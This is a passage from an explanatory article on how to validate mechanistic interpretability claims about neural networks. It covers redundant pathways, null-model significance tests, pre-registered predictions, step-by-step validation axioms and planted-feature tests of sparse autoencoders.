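| Estimation error | A few of 1,000 tests succeed by chance | More data, repeated runs and corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Someone describes a curved relationship with a straight line | A wider choice of explanations |
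| Non-identifiability | Thousands of explanations fit the XOR network perfectly | A narrower choice of explanations, or more informative interventions |
| Measuring something other than what is claimed | A probe finds information in a network, and someone concludes that the network uses it | A comparison with random networks, or a test of the actual claim |

Several problems can occur together. In the random BERT model, the correlations were partly due to chance, and the probe measured information that came from the words. The paper describes non-identifiability as the most fundamental problem because more data of the same kind cannot solve it. Its sources include the underspecification of predictive models and redundancy inside the network.

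### Why redundant pathways mislead ablation studies

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined if it has several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

Suppose a researcher ablates A by setting it to 0. B still copies the input, so the output never changes. Ablating B alone has no effect either. Someone who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, but ablating both makes the output 0 for every input.

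Searching for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output is also misleading. Either A or B alone is enough, so there are two equally small circuits. Preferring simpler explanations does not help choose between them, because the circuits are symmetric.

A different intervention solves the problem. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the output becomes 1. The circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0, because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts all these results.

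Finding the right interventions is much harder in a large network. A network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs to test and about 166 million groups of three. Some backup pathways may be active only for certain inputs, and researchers have found that other parts of a language model can compensate after an ablation. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the network wasn't using the ablated part, while a changed output is evidence that it was, at least if the replacement value is one that normally occurs.

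### Comparison with null models

To find out whether a result depends on what a network has learned, researchers can repeat the whole analysis on null models, such as copies of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well) / (1 + number of null models).

If the real model scores better than all 20 null models, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test is practical even when each analysis takes considerable compute.

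The paper applies it to three kinds of probe, using 100 random copies each time. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT model, but they did not do significantly better than probes of the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than probes of the random copies only in the middle layers. BERT may still have learned about sentiment and grammar in the layers without a significant difference, but the probes' accuracy there is poor evidence of it.

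The third probe estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small language model. The random copies kept the trained token embeddings, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. After all the random layers, R² was still about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did significantly better. The random copies therefore helped separate what the later layers had learned from what was already in the embeddings.

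Different null models test for different spurious explanations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tests whether a direction in a model's activations represents the answer option that a cue points to, and compares it with two other directions. The first comes from repeating the analysis with shuffled labels, which tests whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without any information about the cue. The second is random but resembles typical activations, which tests whether changing the activations in almost any realistic direction would have the same effect.

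A null model can be used to show that an explanation is no better than one for a network without the mechanism, but not to choose between two explanations that both do better. For instance, all the perfect explanations of the XOR network would fit it better than they fit most random networks, because few random networks compute XOR.

### Predictions made before the experiment

An explanation is more convincing if it correctly predicts the result of an intervention that nobody has tried, as Gao and colleagues' explanation of the bracket circuit did. This test only works if researchers decide in advance what would count as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can replace a failed claim with a weaker one afterwards. The thresholds also made the paper's own failures more informative. One led to the discovery that,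 near the end of training, a popular shortcut for estimating the effects of interventions gave estimates that were negatively correlated with the measured effects.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* tests predictions of this kind on a larger scale. It defines a circuit's size as the smallest number of parts that carry the answer. A set of parts counts as carrying the answer if interchange interventions on it work in more than a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Among 30 small networks with perfect accuracy on the same task, the smallest set had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19, and four units in one.

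The researchers then examined seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered their claims in advance, along with the number of interventions they expected each claim to require. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and for 89% of the confirmed claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range. This is a demanding test because the researchers had to predict the number of interventions as well as the result.

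The number of interventions needed depends mainly on how close the best set of parts is to the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a set that works 92% of the time takes about four times as many interventions to confirm as one that works 94% of the time, because the gap is half as large.

The choice of threshold also affects the conclusion. With a threshold of 95%, one language model's circuit grew from two parts to three and shrank back to two during the second half of training, although its accuracy hardly changed. Confirming that three parts are enough rules out chance as an explanation but leaves the mechanism partly unexplained. Several different sets of three can be enough, and the result does not show what the parts compute.

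### Testing the interpretation on new data

Researchers can use held-out data to test interpretations as well as predictions. They write the interpretation using one part of the data, then check whether it holds, unchanged, in the rest. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this with their rules for single weights, and most of the rules failed in the dense models. Allen and colleagues also suggest comparing the interpretations of several types of model. However, a stable interpretation can still be wrong, as with the large weights on suppressor variables.

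New data help most when they separate interpretations that made the same predictions on the old data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about translation into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, and some unit makes the model choose the masculine form. The unit could respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. A random split of the data could not distinguish these interpretations, but a sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor could.

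Lee and colleagues also describe a real case of an interpretation failing on new data. Researchers found a feature for refusing requests by training a sparse autoencoder on conversations, but the feature did not generalise to ordinary web text. The feature may still have been a good description of how the model refuses requests in conversations, which is a narrower claim.

Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at one point in training, so nobody knows whether the circuit would appear in a model trained with another random seed. Evidence from one model is not enough to support a claim about how language models in general do something.

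### Checking every step

An explanation can predict the right output while getting the steps in between wrong. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms to prevent this. They treat an interpretation as a short program with the same number of steps as the network has parts. They also require two translations, one that turns the network's activations into the program's symbols and one that turns the symbols back into activations. The axioms are as follows:

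1. At every step, running the program from the start gives the same symbols as running the network from the start and translating its activations.
2. Each step of the program also gives the right symbols when it begins with the network's own activations.
3. Replacing the first part of the network with the first part of the program, up to any step, leaves the network's final answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single part of the network with the matching step of the program leaves the final answer unchanged.

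Each axiom may fail for up to a share ε of inputs. The first and third axioms are needed because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps is wrong for 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong for up to half of them.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formula (x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂), for example, is true whenever x₁ is true. Each formula given to the network had ten clauses like these and up to five variables, and the network classified 99.76% of new formulas correctly.

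According to their interpretation, the first part of the network reads the clauses. In the second part, 34 hidden units respond to formulas that are true for particular combinations of values. There are only 32 such combinations. If any of these units is active, the network classifies the formula as one that can be true. The researchers described the units in two ways. The simple description lists combinations for each unit and treats the unit as active if the formula is true for any of them. The detailed description uses decision trees, which also allow a combination to make a unit less active.

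| Test of the hidden units' description | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs for which it gets the pattern of active units wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Inputs for which using it in the network changes the final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

These figures are the upper ends of confidence intervals. The simple lists preserve the final answer better but are much worse at predicting what the units do, so someone who checked only the answers would have chosen the less accurate description.

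Translating a program's results back into activations can also make a description look better than it is. The researchers counted a unit as active if its activation was above 0.5, but set active units to 2 when they put the program's results back into the network. Without this amplification, the final answer changed for 13.5% of inputs with the simple lists and for 24.9% with the decision trees.

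Palumbo and colleagues also tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition, which passed all four axioms with an ε of 0.000335. But they counted two results of the middle step as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed. When they required the numbers to match after rounding to one decimal place, the error rate on the first two axioms was 100%. The trigonometric explanation therefore predicts the network's answers very well but does not capture its exact intermediate values.

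The researchers consider their axioms necessary but perhaps not always sufficient. Two different programs could both satisfy them, so checking the axioms can reveal a wrong step in an explanation but can't show that an explanation that passes is the only one.

### Networks with a known mechanism

The most direct way to test an interpretability method is to build a network with a known algorithm and check whether the method finds it. For example, the designer of the network with two redundant units knows that both units copy the input, so a method that returns only one of them gives an incorrect result. Like parameter recovery, this tests the method but provides no evidence that real networks work the same way.

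Researchers can also plant features instead of a whole algorithm. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 features. They then trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations, specifying how many features to look for. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only three. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

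In a more realistic test, some features were far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder now accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Without knowing the true features, a researcher would have had little reason to prefer TopK, because all four types reconstructed the activations about equally well.

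These results are good evidence that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee the right features. They are weaker evidence about how often autoencoders fail on language models, whose features are unlikely to be random and independent. Planted features also cannot test whether a method recovers how a network combines its features into an algorithm. A method that fails on a planted algorithm clearly has a problem, but one that succeeds may have done so because the network was much tidier than a trained one.

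### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Researchers disagree about how much it matters if several explanations pass every test. Pragmatists think an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network, so they can accept more than one. Realists want to know which algorithm the network actually uses.

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that interchange interventions, which change part of a network's activations, can switch on a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use. The intervention then has the expected effect for the wrong reason. Wu and colleagues, who had used such interventions to look for algorithms in a language model, replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued, among other things, that the explanations its method produces are still useful for prediction and control.

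A small example shows how a dormant pathway can mislead. Let s be 1 or −1, and suppose a layer has two activations. The first, h₁, equals s, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second, h₂, is 0 for every input. The output is

s + 2h₂,

where s reaches the output by another route. The network therefore always outputs s, and this layer plays no part in it.

Suppose a researcher thinks that the average of h₁ and h₂ carries s to the output. This average is −½ when s is −1 and ½ when s is 1. To test the idea, the researcher runs the network with s = −1 and raises the average to ½ by adding 1 to both activations. This makes h₂ equal to 1, so the output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, as predicted. The test also works in the other direction.

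The researcher has found a way to control the output that the network never uses. Replacing the whole layer reveals the mistake. With s = 1, the layer's activations are 1 and 0. Putting both into the run with s = −1 leaves h₂ at 0, so the output stays at −1.

Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation resolves the dispute. This works if the purpose is only to change the output, because the average of h₁ and h₂ does that reliably. But a pragmatist who also wants to predict what happens when someone replaces the whole layer has to reject the explanation, as a realist would. The two views therefore differ less in practice when an explanation has to predict the effects of a wider range of interventions.

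Pragmatists may also need to know about every pathway. In the network with units A and B, an explanation based on A alone is enough to predict the normal output. But someone who relied on it to remove the behaviour would delete A and see no change.

Some explanations may be impossible to tell apart, which is a problem for realists. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations make identical predictions. A realist could reply that these are two descriptions of one mechanism, as McCracken and colleagues argue about the clock and the pizza. That reply is less plausible for circuits that contain different units. Choosing the simplest circuit is not a convincing solution either, because one extra unit is hardly a reason to reject a completely different explanation.

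*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours the pragmatic view but argues that both sides need to ask whether the evidence supports only one explanation. Realists cannot know that they have found the true algorithm if the evidence supports others equally well. Pragmatists can choose their own purpose, but once they specify which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, how well each explanation does is objective. If several do equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For the network with two redundant units, a researcher who had tested circuits only on ordinary inputs would report that either unit is sufficient, without claiming to know which one the network uses.
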